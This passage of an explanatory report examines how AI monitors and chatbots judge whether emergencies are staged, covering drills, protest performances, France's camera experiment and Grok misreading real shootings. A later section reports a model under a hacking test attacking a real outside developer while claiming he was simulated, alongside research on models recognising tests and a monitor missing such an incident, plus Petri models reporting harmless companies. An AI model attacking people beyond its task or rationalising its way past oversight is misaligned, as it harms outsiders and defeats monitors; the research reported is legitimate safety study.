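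For the third step, the school can use what its planners have already written. Los Angeles County's *Controller/Evaluator Handbook* (2024) for a hospital exercise gives the hours, the kinds of organizations taking part and the plans they will test, and states that no patients will actually move. The school's notice would say that one person will be armed, describe the officer's clothing and rifle, and give the planned route. Only the people handling alerts should see these details, because an attacker could copy them.

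In the fourth step, it would be safer to give the monitor's alert the CAP status "Actual" than "Exercise", and to send it only to the reviewer and the drill's controller, with a note that it may match Thursday's exercise. "Exercise" would mean that only participants should act on the alert, and police software might filter it out. The monitor doesn't have enough information to justify that. If either recipient forwards the alert, the note should go with it. At Kenwood, the principal acted on an alert that reviewers had already canceled.

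Finally, anyone in the building, including a student, should be able to declare a real emergency. The *Exercise Plan* template already gives real-world emergencies priority over the exercise. Some students will make false declarations, deliberately or in panic, but these only interrupt a drill. The organizers can restart it with a new notice once they know everyone is safe.

### An attack, a forged notice and a drill that overruns

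Suppose a man with a rifle enters through the west door at 10:12. The notice doesn't cover that camera, so the alert goes out without a label. A reviewer who knows about the drill may still assume the man is the officer and has taken a wrong turn. The reviewer should treat the alert as they would on any other day. They can radio the controller to ask where the officer is, but shouldn't hold up the alert if nobody answers.

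An attacker in the east wing is much harder to identify. If the cameras show two armed people, the count alone contradicts the notice. If they show only one at a time, and the attacker resembles the officer, the monitor may match both to the drill. The controller would still get the alerts and might notice that the officer is somewhere else, or a participant might see real blood and call out "real-world emergency," but either could take too long. If the officer brings a loaded gun by mistake, the footage could still match the notice, so somebody has to check the weapon before the drill starts.

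The forged notice is easier to handle. The operator ignores any notice without a valid signature and finds out who sent it. An attacker who has taken over the principal's account can sign a notice, so the operator should also confirm each one by calling a number already on file. Even if a forgery passes both checks, the monitor still delivers its alerts, and a controller who knows of no drill will probably raise the alarm. This protection fails if the attacker can also choose who receives the alerts, so the school should fix the list of possible controllers in advance.

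An attacker could also resend a genuine notice from an earlier drill. Expiry times stop most such attempts, but the date has to include the year. CAP dates do, but the older American broadcast format has no year in its time stamp, and the FCC decided that adding one would be too burdensome. An old alert in that format could therefore pass the time check on the same date a year later, which would matter for a school that holds its drill on the same day every year.

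The notice expires at 10:30, so if the drill is still running at 10:35, the officer's rifle sets off an ordinary alert. The reviewer can see that a drill was due to end five minutes earlier and call the controller, but police might still come. The monitor could reduce this risk by reminding the organizer at 10:25 to end the drill or send a verified extension. It shouldn't extend the notice by itself just because the scene still looks like a drill, since an attack that began at 10:29 could look the same.

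### Why the monitor should stay on

Many operators would find it simpler to turn off alerts during drills. This prevents false alarms and spares reviewers from checking them. A school that holds ten one-hour drills in a year of 1,260 school hours would be without alerts for less than 1 percent of the time.

That figure understates the risk because people respond differently during a drill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of somebody calling the police within a minute of an attack starting is 90 percent on an ordinary day but 30 percent during a drill, because people assume the shots and screams are part of the exercise. Suppose also that the monitor catches 80 percent of attacks, whether or not anyone calls.

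| | Ordinary day | During a drill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody raises the alarm, monitor off | 10% | 70% |
| Chance that nobody raises the alarm, monitor on | 2% | 14% |
| Reduction due to the monitor | 8 points | 56 points |

With these numbers, an hour of monitoring is worth seven times as much during a drill as at other times. Drills take up less than 1 percent of school hours, but turning off the alerts during them would lose about 5 percent of the monitor's benefit, even if attacks were equally likely at any hour. An attacker who knew the schedule could make the loss much larger by attacking during a drill.

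The calculation assumes that somebody acts on the monitor's alerts. The best argument for turning them off is that a reviewer who gets 40 alerts about the same officer may well ignore the 41st. The monitor can reduce the reviewer's load by grouping alerts that follow the officer along the planned route and separately reporting a second armed person or an armed person in the wrong place.

The school can also prevent alerts that match the drill from automatically setting off a siren or calling the police. The controller and the reviewer would still receive those alerts immediately, and either could call for help.

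## Protest performances and political theater

A protest performance usually has organizers, as a drill does, but they may not want to tell the police or a camera operator what they are planning. When people lie down outside a parliament covered in fake blood, the performance is the protest itself, whereas a drill is practice for something else.

### Real acts that imitate violence

In a die-in, protesters lie on the ground as if they were dead, often for a set number of minutes. Other groups stage mock executions with a hooded prisoner and a prop rifle, or carry coffins through the streets. Many protesters wear masks or animal costumes, which can hide the wearer from a detector and from the police.

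The label "staged" fits the simulated deaths in a die-in but not the protest itself, since participants may be blocking a real road and some may get hurt. The label "real" can be just as unhelpful. In November 1992, members of the AIDS activist group ACT UP carried the body of Mark Lowe Fisher through Manhattan in an open coffin. The procession looked like a mock funeral, but Fisher had died of AIDS and had asked for a political funeral. A monitor that labeled the body "real" would have been correct, but nobody needed an ambulance.

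Costumed protesters can also suffer real harm. In October 2025, a federal officer in Portland, Oregon, sprayed a chemical irritant into the air vent of protester Seth Todd's inflatable frog costume. The costume would have made it very hard to tell on camera whether Todd was struggling to breathe.

A monitor should therefore give separate answers about danger, medical need and expression.

| Scene | Is anyone in danger? | Does anyone need medical help? | Is it political expression? |
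|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty people lie in a closed-off square with fake blood on their clothes | Probably not | Unknown until someone checks | Yes |
| An actor aims a rifle at a kneeling "prisoner" | Unknown until someone checks the rifle | Not yet | Yes |
| An officer sprays irritant into a protester's costume | Yes | Probably | Yes, on the protester's part |
| A man with a loaded pistol joins a mock execution | Yes | Not yet | Yes for the actors, whatever the man intends |

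A "yes" in the last column is a reason for police to leave the performance alone, but it should never lower the estimates in the other two columns, because a performance can contain an injured person or a real gun. The monitor can't decide whether a protest is lawful, because that may depend on a permit, a court order or who owns the square. It can at most report signs of a protest and leave the legal question to a person.

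### France's Olympic experiment

France tested AI camera monitoring on large crowds around the 2024 Olympics, and the official evaluation documents what went wrong. A May 2023 law let police and transport companies use AI to analyze camera footage at sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a high risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, but it banned facial recognition. The software could look for eight types of event: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusions into restricted areas, people on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires.

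*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the independent Comité d'évaluation, found that the software's results varied greatly by type of event. It detected intrusions, wrong-way movement and overcrowding fairly well. The four types below matter most for protests. SNCF is France's national railway, and RATP runs the Paris metro.

| Event type | Result | Main problems |
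|---|---|---|
| Person on the ground | Very poor in both places that tried it, Paris and Cannes | The software confused people with objects of similar size, and fallen people with people lying down on purpose |
| Crowd movement | Too few alerts to judge | Operators chose settings that produced few alerts, and groups walking calmly in one direction could look like a rush |
| Weapons | Poor at the Cannes film festival, better at a later Christmas market | Outstretched arms, bag straps and pushchairs set off alerts, and the software missed some police guns held close to the body |
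| Abandoned objects | At SNCF during the Olympics, 168 of 270 alerts were false and only 21 were useful | The software flagged station furniture, puddles and reflections, and sometimes people sitting still |

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. Wintics, which supplied the other operators, had decided that its software wasn't good enough at it. Cannes got better results at the Christmas market, partly by using lower cameras and better settings. Cannes's software then detected soldiers' rifles and a fake gun won at a fairground stall. Better detection won't help with a mock execution, because the software will detect the prop guns too.

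Many of the other failures came from differences between where developers had trained the software and where operators used it. Cameras hung too high, rain left puddles, and workers added furniture to stations for the Games. At the film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

The evaluation gives little information about what the software missed, because operators rarely had people watch the same footage to check. The Comité d'évaluation wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or simulating a fire, to test whether the software raised an alert. RATP declined to stage a crowd movement in a closed station because it wasn't sure the law allowed it.

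The software dated from 2024, and its operators could adjust it but not retrain it. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes with puddles. They would still have trouble telling whether someone fell by accident or lay down on purpose, because a protester can choose to fall.

### A die-in as a fall detector would see it

Suppose sixty protesters lie down in a square for ten minutes. A detector that looks for human shapes close to the ground will find sixty. Checking how they got there gives it some useful evidence, since protesters usually lower themselves with their hands and pick a clean spot. But if the organizers play a recording of gunfire and everyone drops at once, the movement will look much more like a real shooting.

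The operator then has to decide how often the detector should repeat an alert. RATP set its software to wait at least 30 seconds before repeating the same alert from the same part of a camera's view. With that setting, the die-in could produce about 20 alerts. If the operator lengthened the wait to ten minutes, the reviewer would get one alert at the start, and a participant who had a heart attack four minutes later would not trigger another.

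Even a timely alert might not help much. The French systems told the operator what type of event they had detected but did not mark it on the image. A "person on the ground" alert is useful when one person is lying on a platform, but when sixty people are lying in a square, the operator still has to find out which of them needs help.

The best evidence from the camera probably comes when the die-in ends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 2,000 participants needs medical help on a hot day. While everyone lies still, that person looks like all the others, so the footage has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A minute after the organizers end the die-in, 90 percent of the people who need help are still on the ground, compared with 0.5 percent of the healthy participants. Staying down then has a likelihood ratio of 180 and raises the probability that a person needs help from 0.05 percent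 to about 8 percent.

An 8 percent chance easily justifies sending a steward over to ask, "Are you all right?" It would not justify sending armed police.

Waiting for the performance to end could be fatal, however, because the chance of surviving cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent for every minute without CPR or a defibrillator. Organizers can spot a real emergency better than a camera can by having first-aiders walk among the participants and agreeing on a phrase that means a problem is real, as exercise planners do. The monitor can then watch the first-aiders. A first-aider kneeling over one participant and waving for help is better evidence of an emergency than anything the participants do while pretending to be dead.

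### Slogans, art and music on Meta's platforms

Protest speech online can be just as hard to judge. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets an outside board overrule its decisions about individual posts.

The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) concerned a cartoon posted on Facebook in July 2022. It showed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with a beard that formed a fist around a chained woman. The caption included "marg bar Khamenei," literally "death to Khamenei." Another user reported the post, and a human moderator removed it as a threat. When the user who posted it appealed, Meta's automated system closed the appeal without human review.

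The Oversight Board found that the slogan meant "down with Khamenei" in this setting and was not a credible threat. It also rejected any general rule about "death to" slogans. The same words about Salman Rushdie would be far more alarming, because Iran's leadership had called for his death and people had tried to kill him. The moderator had followed Meta's internal guidance correctly, so the fault lay in the guidance. Meta took more than a month to restore the post, and by then the government's hijab day, which the author was protesting, had passed.

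Meta accepted the ruling and told its moderators to allow the slogan. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* reports that the board later found about 30 percent more Instagram posts with the slogan than before, but no significant change on Facebook. This suggests the new guidance helped on Instagram, although people may simply have used the slogan more often.

In the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* case, an Indigenous artist posted a picture of a belt woven from shells, made in response to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school in Canada. Its title was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man," a phrase that sums up the policy behind such schools. One classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech with low confidence. Another predicted that many people might see it, so the system sent it to a human reviewer.

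That was a reasonable way to handle an uncertain case, but the moderator removed the post, and a second moderator upheld the removal on appeal. The Oversight Board disagreed because the post as a whole plainly condemned the phrase. The title was in quotation marks, and the artist had written that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story." Meta could not explain why two people had made the same mistake, because its moderators don't record their reasons. Its guidance may have contributed to the mistake by telling moderators to lean toward removal when the intent behind hateful words was unclear.

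Performers of drill, a kind of rap popular with young Black people in Britain, also adopt violent roles, though their music is often not protest. In January 2022 London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Meta's specialist staff decided it contained a veiled threat because it referred to a shooting in 2017. They removed a 21-second clip from one account and 52 posts from others. Meta then added the clip to a bank of banned material, and software removed matching posts another 112 times.

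The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) found too little evidence that a drill clip contained a credible threat and said that Meta should have given more weight to the clip's artistic nature. Boasting about violence is part of the genre, so violent lyrics are weak evidence of what a performer will do. The police may know about a feud that a moderator doesn't, and such information can be valuable, as knowledge of the police visits to the attacker's home would have been in the Tumbler Ridge case. But a platform has to judge the evidence for itself. According to corrected police figures, the force made 992 requests to platforms about musical content in a year, all concerning drill. This focus could reflect real gang violence, bias or both.

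Automated matching can repeat one human mistake across many posts. In another case, 215 users appealed removals of a cartoon that criticized the police in Colombia, and 98 percent of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in its bank until the board took up the case, according to Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*. A successful appeal should at least prompt someone to check the bank entry, since a matching system can't detect that an image means something different in a new post or that the original decision was wrong.

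### Finding the injured person without deterring the protest

Police and organizers have good reasons to want a monitor at a large performance, because it could help medics find a participant who is really hurt and help police spot a real rifle among the props. To raise fewer false alarms about staged injuries and prop rifles, the monitor needs context, such as which theater group is performing, what its members are carrying and what they plan to do. Collecting this information also gives the monitor's operator more knowledge of the protest.

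Civil-liberties groups object that some people may stay home from a protest if they expect software to record their attendance, even if the software works perfectly and nobody misuses the record. France's rights ombudsman raised the same possibility. The French software couldn't identify anyone, but the Comité d'évaluation acknowledged that, after an alert, operators could follow a person by eye from one camera to the next.

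The committee found no sign that the experiment had either deterred people from moving about freely or encouraged them to do so. In its survey of 1,005 people, 81 percent favored AI cameras that detect risky situations without recognizing individuals. Most said they would feel at ease and free around such cameras. Yet 62 percent thought AI would make general surveillance seem normal, and 59 percent saw a risk of misuse.

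The national survey is weak evidence about protest. The experiment covered sports and cultural events, and someone going to a football match has less to fear from being seen than someone demonstrating against the government. Only one person in five claimed to know exactly what the experiment was, and a camera can't deter people who don't know what it does. A national sample can also hide a strong effect on the small number of people who protest.

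There is better evidence that surveillance can change behavior in general. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. But reading an article is much less public than joining a march, so the size of that fall can't be used to estimate how many protesters would stay away.

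Protesters may fear being identified and arrested afterward, as happened to Nikolay Glukhin in Russia. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the protest online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of facial recognition. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and warned that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect.

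The case involved identification, so it doesn't show that a fall detector deters anyone, but it does suggest where to set limits. A monitor could report "one person still down near the fountain" to a first-aider without identifying anyone or storing a record that a protest took place. Organizers could choose to tell the operator about their props in a notice that the operator deletes afterward. But operators shouldn't treat the lack of a notice as a sign of danger, because that would pressure every group to report its plans to the authorities.

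Such limits would make the monitor less accurate. It would raise more alerts about props and could not learn from past protests. That seems acceptable for now, since the French software was so poor at finding people on the ground that a few volunteers with first-aid training would probably have done better. The argument for giving a monitor more information would be stronger if a detector could reliably find someone who had collapsed during a die-in.

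### What French and European law now allow

France has kept extending its experiment, although the evidence for it is thin. Parliamentary reports and the evaluation committee concluded that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games, according to Dumortier (2026). A report by the French Sénat found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it, though it noted that all the system's users had praised the technology.

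The original authorization ran until March 31, 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension was unrelated to the bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts. Parliament later renewed the experiment until 2027, and a security law that the council largely upheld in the summer of 2026 extends it to 2030.

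According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the new law also extends the experiment to the surroundings of buildings and places open to the public that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The authorities can authorize the software's use there for up to three months and renew the authorization for as long as the threat persists. The 2023 law did not list political demonstrations among the events it covered, but under the new one, a camera installed to protect a building could easily film a die-in on its steps.

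The European Union's AI Act restricts some ways of monitoring protests. Since February 2025 it has banned the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. It also bans systems that infer a person's political opinions from biometric data such as facial features. Neither ban appears to cover software that detects guns or people lying on the ground without identifying anyone. Software that labels a crowd "protest" because of its banners probably isn't covered either, since it doesn't infer anything from people's faces or bodies.

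The Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management and human oversight. After a 16-month delay, those duties will apply to standalone systems in areas such as law enforcement from December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The Act takes full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

Even then, the duties may not apply to the French software. The Comité d'évaluation thought it probably wasn't high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that only improve the result of work a person has already done. That reading is doubtful because SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so usually nobody has looked at the footage before the software raises an alert.

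## Real events taken for performances or tests

A first-aider who checks on a protester who turns out to be covered in fake blood loses a minute, but deciding that a wounded person is acting can do much more harm. Chatbots publicly made the second kind of mistake several times in 2025, when people asked them whether videos of real attacks were genuine.

### Two shootings that Grok got wrong

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. Videos of the shooting spread on X, where users can tag the chatbot Grok in a post and get a public reply. One user asked whether Kirk could have survived. Grok answered that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and "survives this one easily," according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. When another user pointed out that Kirk had been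 shot in the neck, Grok called the video a "meme edit" with effects added for comedy, and wrote, "No actual harm; he's fine and active as ever."

The video was authentic. Another Grok reply cited confirmation of Kirk's death by news outlets and President Trump but still described the matter as a meme. By the next morning, Grok was describing the killing as real, though it also mentioned a "meme video" that it called unrelated. In at least one exchange, therefore, Grok had the right information but gave the wrong explanation for it.

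"No actual harm" would have been a bad inference even from an edited video, since people make memes about real shootings.

On December 14, 2025, attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrested a gun from one of them. When a user asked Grok for the story behind a video of the struggle, Grok replied that it seemed to be an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, perhaps to trim it. The reply, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, ended, "It may be staged; authenticity is uncertain." Many news organizations, however, verified the video, according to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*.

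Chopra's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone, and admitted the mistake only after a user pressed it to look again. Its answers improved gradually as users kept correcting it, according to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*. Relying on users to correct a chatbot is a poor method, since Grok repeated its mistake when users objected after the Kirk shooting. A chatbot that gives way to insistent users may also give way to those who are wrong.

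The problem was still occurring in March 2026, when Grok insisted that a real photo of a large fire in Glasgow was AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). That August, Full Fact (2026) reported that it had tested Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on claims it was checking. Several models gave misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had already published the correct answer.

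Chatbots also mistake fake footage for real. In June 2025, hundreds of X users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport. Grok sometimes contradicted itself within minutes, answering one user that the video "likely shows real damage" and another that it was "likely not authentic," according to Michigan Public (2025). The answer a user got therefore depended partly on luck.

These cases show that a chatbot can dismiss a real killing in fluent, confident language when the victim's death is already in the news. They don't show how often chatbots make such mistakes, because fact-checkers were looking for errors, and Grok's are unusually easy to find because it replies in public.

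### What happens to the victims

A bullet grazed Arsen Ostrovsky's head in the Bondi Beach attack, and he gave television interviews at the scene, bandaged and covered in blood. AAP's *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* reports that social media users then shared an AI-generated picture of a film crew standing around him while someone applied make-up. They said it proved he was a "crisis actor," a person who pretends to be a victim of a staged attack.

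Chopra reports that users also shared a Grok answer that called an authentic photo of a bloodied survivor "staged" or "fake." Such an answer helps people spread the rumor because it looks like an impartial second opinion. Grok also misidentified a picture of al Ahmed, who was in hospital with gunshot wounds, as one of an Israeli hostage held by Hamas.

After the Kirk shooting, Grok told users that Michael Mallinson was the suspect. It cited CNN, The New York Times and Fox News, but none of them had reported this, according to a NewsGuard article in the AI Incident Database. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto. The article also discusses the "liar's dividend," the advantage liars gain when fakes are common enough that people doubt genuine evidence.

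There is no good evidence that any of these answers delayed an ambulance or the police. Emergency services had plenty of other information about both shootings. The danger is probably greater in a smaller emergency with one witness, such as somebody watching a livestream who asks a chatbot whether the blood is real and then decides not to call for help. It would be greater still if a call center used a similar model to sort incoming videos. People can also lose time to this mistake without software, as the audience in the Moscow theater did in the first moments.

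### Possible causes

Nobody outside xAI can say exactly why its chatbot, Grok, called the Kirk video a meme. Four explanations are plausible, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

**Repeating what people post.** Users rush to explain breaking news, often wrongly, and chatbots repeat their conclusions, according to eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. This fits the Mallinson case well, since X users had already named him. It is less clear whether this explains the palm tree, or whether users had called the Kirk video a comedy edit before Grok did.

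**Events after training.** A model's training data end on some date, and anything later can look wrong to it. The next part describes direct evidence that models sometimes treat a recent date as a sign that a situation is artificial, though that evidence comes from a different model in a different setting. Searching the web should help, but Full Fact's results and the Kirk exchange suggest that it isn't always enough.

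Models learn from text that includes thrillers, film scripts and jokes, and shootings are probably far more common in that text than in most people's lives. A model could therefore start out overestimating the chance that a shooting is fictional. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require training similar models with and without the fiction.

**Pressure to give an answer.** Someone who asks "Is this real?" wants a yes or a no, and developers may reward models for giving one. This is also conjecture in Grok's case. Its Bondi answer did say "authenticity is uncertain," but only after a confident story about a palm tree.

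### A real person taken for part of a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. The model wrote that the developer was a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why.

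They replayed the episode in a sealed simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real and unconnected to the test. The more edits they made, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

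The investigators also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the developer, all favoring the conclusion that the developer was simulated. In about 12 percent of answers, a model cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 that June. In about 17 percent, it argued that a properly designed exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the developer had to be part of the exercise. A school monitor could make the same error by reasoning that nobody would be allowed to bring a real rifle into the building, so the rifle must be a prop.

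A rarer argument was that agreement among several independent sources about the date showed how good the simulation was. People who believe in crisis actors argue similarly when they treat a victim's consistent story as proof of careful planning. But if a perfect staging would produce exactly the same evidence as a real attack, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't favor staging. The judgment then depends only on the base rate, and elaborate hoaxes with dozens of wounded people are extremely rare.

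Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning," reaching whichever conclusion let it finish the task. They suspect training rewarded this, but they had no access to the training process. The replay was also a simulation, and some models noticed, but the investigators believe this didn't undermine their findings about Mythos 5.

Anthropic had a similar incident and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed it, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. A monitor that accepts a system's claim that "this is only a simulation" can miss a real danger, just as a guard can if he believes an armed man who says he is rehearsing.

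### How well models recognize a test

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, provides the best measurements of whether language models can tell an artificial situation from a real one. Researchers study this ability because a model that recognizes a safety test might behave better during the test than afterward.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues built the first large benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench*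 (2026) that the best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents.

People did about as well as the models on the ordinary chats. The figures below come from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which added 37 open models to the comparison.

| Who judged the chats | AUROC | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
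| People | 0.819 | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.789 | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.760 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, the best of the open models | 0.714 | 66.0% |

Newer models do better. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and at each of the three companies with several models in the test, the newest scored highest. In the UK institute's simulated hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

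Calibration is much worse than these scores suggest. AUROC measures only whether tests score higher than real conversations, so a model can do well while giving both far too high a probability of being a test. When Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts that all came from real use, the models classified them as tests about half the time. The classifications also depended on which model had written the replies, which should not have mattered.

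Asking whether an event is staged may itself create suspicion. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic measurement that looked inside a model for signs that it recognized a test, without asking it anything. The signs appeared in about 26 percent of problems from one coding test and 16 percent of another test, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. The two studies used different transcripts and methods, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, asking a chatbot "Is this staged?" may produce a more suspicious answer than asking "What is happening here?"

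Telling a model about its situation doesn't reliably make it better at judging whether it is being tested. When Nayan and colleagues added a line saying that the assistant was being tested, 21 of 35 models became worse at telling tests from real use, and models trained to follow instructions tended to become less well calibrated. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were talking to real users still gave a 15 to 55 percent chance that they were being evaluated. That doubt was reasonable, because they were actually in an experiment.

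### Why this says little about judging people

Models' skill at spotting tests seems to depend largely on recognizing what tests look like. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions, tidy wording or a line about grading. Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like test questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best open model scored only 0.622, and several that had done well on the chats fell to about chance or below. A school play has no multiple-choice format, so a monitor would have to learn different signs to recognize one.

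Even a seemingly clear sign of a test can be ambiguous. One transcript in EvalDetectBench contained a request for a spreadsheet of profits and losses, followed by "We will also grade your final message." Two models took the grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 wrongly but sensibly classified the task as practical work, reasoning that people review work in real offices too.

Base rates differ as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 sessions is a test, and that a very accurate model calls 90 percent of tests and only 1 percent of real sessions "simulated." In a million sessions, it would correctly flag 900 tests and wrongly flag 9,990 real sessions, so more than nine in ten of the flagged sessions would be real. The situation is reversed for a gun detector in a school, because nearly all the rifle-shaped objects it finds are harmless. A level of suspicion that suits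 one job would therefore be badly wrong for the other.

Finally, a monitor can correctly recognize a test and still be wrong to conclude that nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5 was in a test when it attacked the developer, but it mistakenly treated the developer, who was outside the test, as part of it. A monitor might make the same mistake during a drill by assuming that everyone in the corridor is taking part.

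### Alarms about clean water

Models can also take invented situations too seriously. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model acts out scenarios to see how another behaves. Some scenarios placed the tested models inside a company that was hiding something. They sometimes tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

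Anthropic suggested that the models were responding to the pattern of the story more than to any harm. That seems right, since secret documents and complicit managers usually lead to a whistleblower in fiction, whatever the company is hiding. It isn't clear that the models believed the company was real, because a model that recognized a test might play along. But Petri's scenarios are fairly convincing. Of the 13 benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared, models recognized Petri as a test least often.

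This error differs from Grok's. Asking whether anyone would be hurt if the story were true would have prevented a report about clean water, without any need to decide whether the company existed. Grok's users were asking about a man with a gunshot wound to the neck. The possible harm was obvious, but Grok was wrong about whether it had happened.

### Suspicion and a cheap check

Signs of staging should lower a monitor's estimate of the chance that someone is in danger. But if the event would involve serious harm if it were real, the monitor shouldn't skip an easy check on the person's safety just because it suspects staging.

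Suppose that a theme park hires actors to lie around in stage blood every October, and that a monitor finds 1,000 people lying down with blood on them. Fifty are really hurt. The monitor labels 90 percent of the actors "staged," along with 20 percent of the injured visitors. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Really hurt | Acting | Chance that a person is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the monitor finds | 50 | 950 | 5% |
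| People it labels "staged" | 10 | 855 | about 1.2% |

The label lowers the estimated chance of an injury by about three-quarters. But if the park ignored everyone with that label, 10 of the 50 injured people would get no help. An employee could ask each of the 865 labeled people whether they are all right. At a minute each, this would take about 14 hours over the month, or less than an hour and a half for each injured person found, which is clearly worth it.

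The rule becomes harder to justify as the number of actors grows. With 100 times as many actors and the same 50 injuries, employees would spend more than 140 hours for each injured person they found in the "staged" group. The park would then need a quicker check, such as looking at the camera again after a minute or radioing the actors' supervisor. If the supervisor confirms that a particular actor is lying at that spot, the park can reasonably skip the visit, because that confirmation is better evidence than the monitor's assessment.

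The check also has to put little burden on the person being checked. A question from an employee is far less of a burden than a visit from armed police, which the students at Kenwood experienced. A check is useful only if its result can change the decision. For a chatbot, the obvious check on the Kirk video was to look for news reports, and Grok cited such reports in one reply while still calling the killing a meme. An operator can guard against this by listing in advance the findings that would prove an emergency is real, and having the monitor raise an alert whenever one of them appears, however staged the scene looks.

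## Choosing a threshold and a response when either mistake is costly

Most alerts come without proof that the emergency is real, so someone has to decide how likely an attack must be to justify sending armed police. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The break-even probability

Call the probability that an event is real p, the cost of a false alarm C_f and the cost of a miss C_m. Suppose for now that an operator can only send armed police or do nothing. Sending them is a mistake if the event is staged, so the average cost of that choice is (1 − p) × C_f. Doing nothing is a mistake if the event is real, so its average cost is p × C_m. Sending police is the better choice when p × C_m is greater than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

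**p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)**

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so a school has to decide how many needless armed responses it would accept to avoid one miss, but it doesn't have to put a price on a child's life.

In the corridor example, when people fled from a rifle-shaped object, the chance of a real attack was 7.4 percent on an ordinary day and 0.8 percent on a costume day. If missing a real attack is 100 times as bad as a needless armed response, the threshold for sending armed police is 1/101, or about 1 percent, so they should go only on the ordinary day. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 percent and they should go on both days.

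A school board doesn't need to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a needless response. On ordinary days there are about 12.5 staged scenes with people fleeing for every real one, so responding to such a scene is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 12.5 times as bad as a needless response. On costume days the threshold rises to about 125 times. Board members who think a miss is 20 times as bad and those who think it is 100 times as bad will therefore both choose to respond on ordinary days and not on costume days.

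People who favor very high ratios may not expect how many false alarms they produce. At 1,000 to 1, even a rifle-shaped object that nobody runs from barely reaches the threshold on an ordinary day, because 1 in 1,000 such objects belongs to an attacker. The school would then send armed police to 999 harmless students for every attacker.

### What the two costs include

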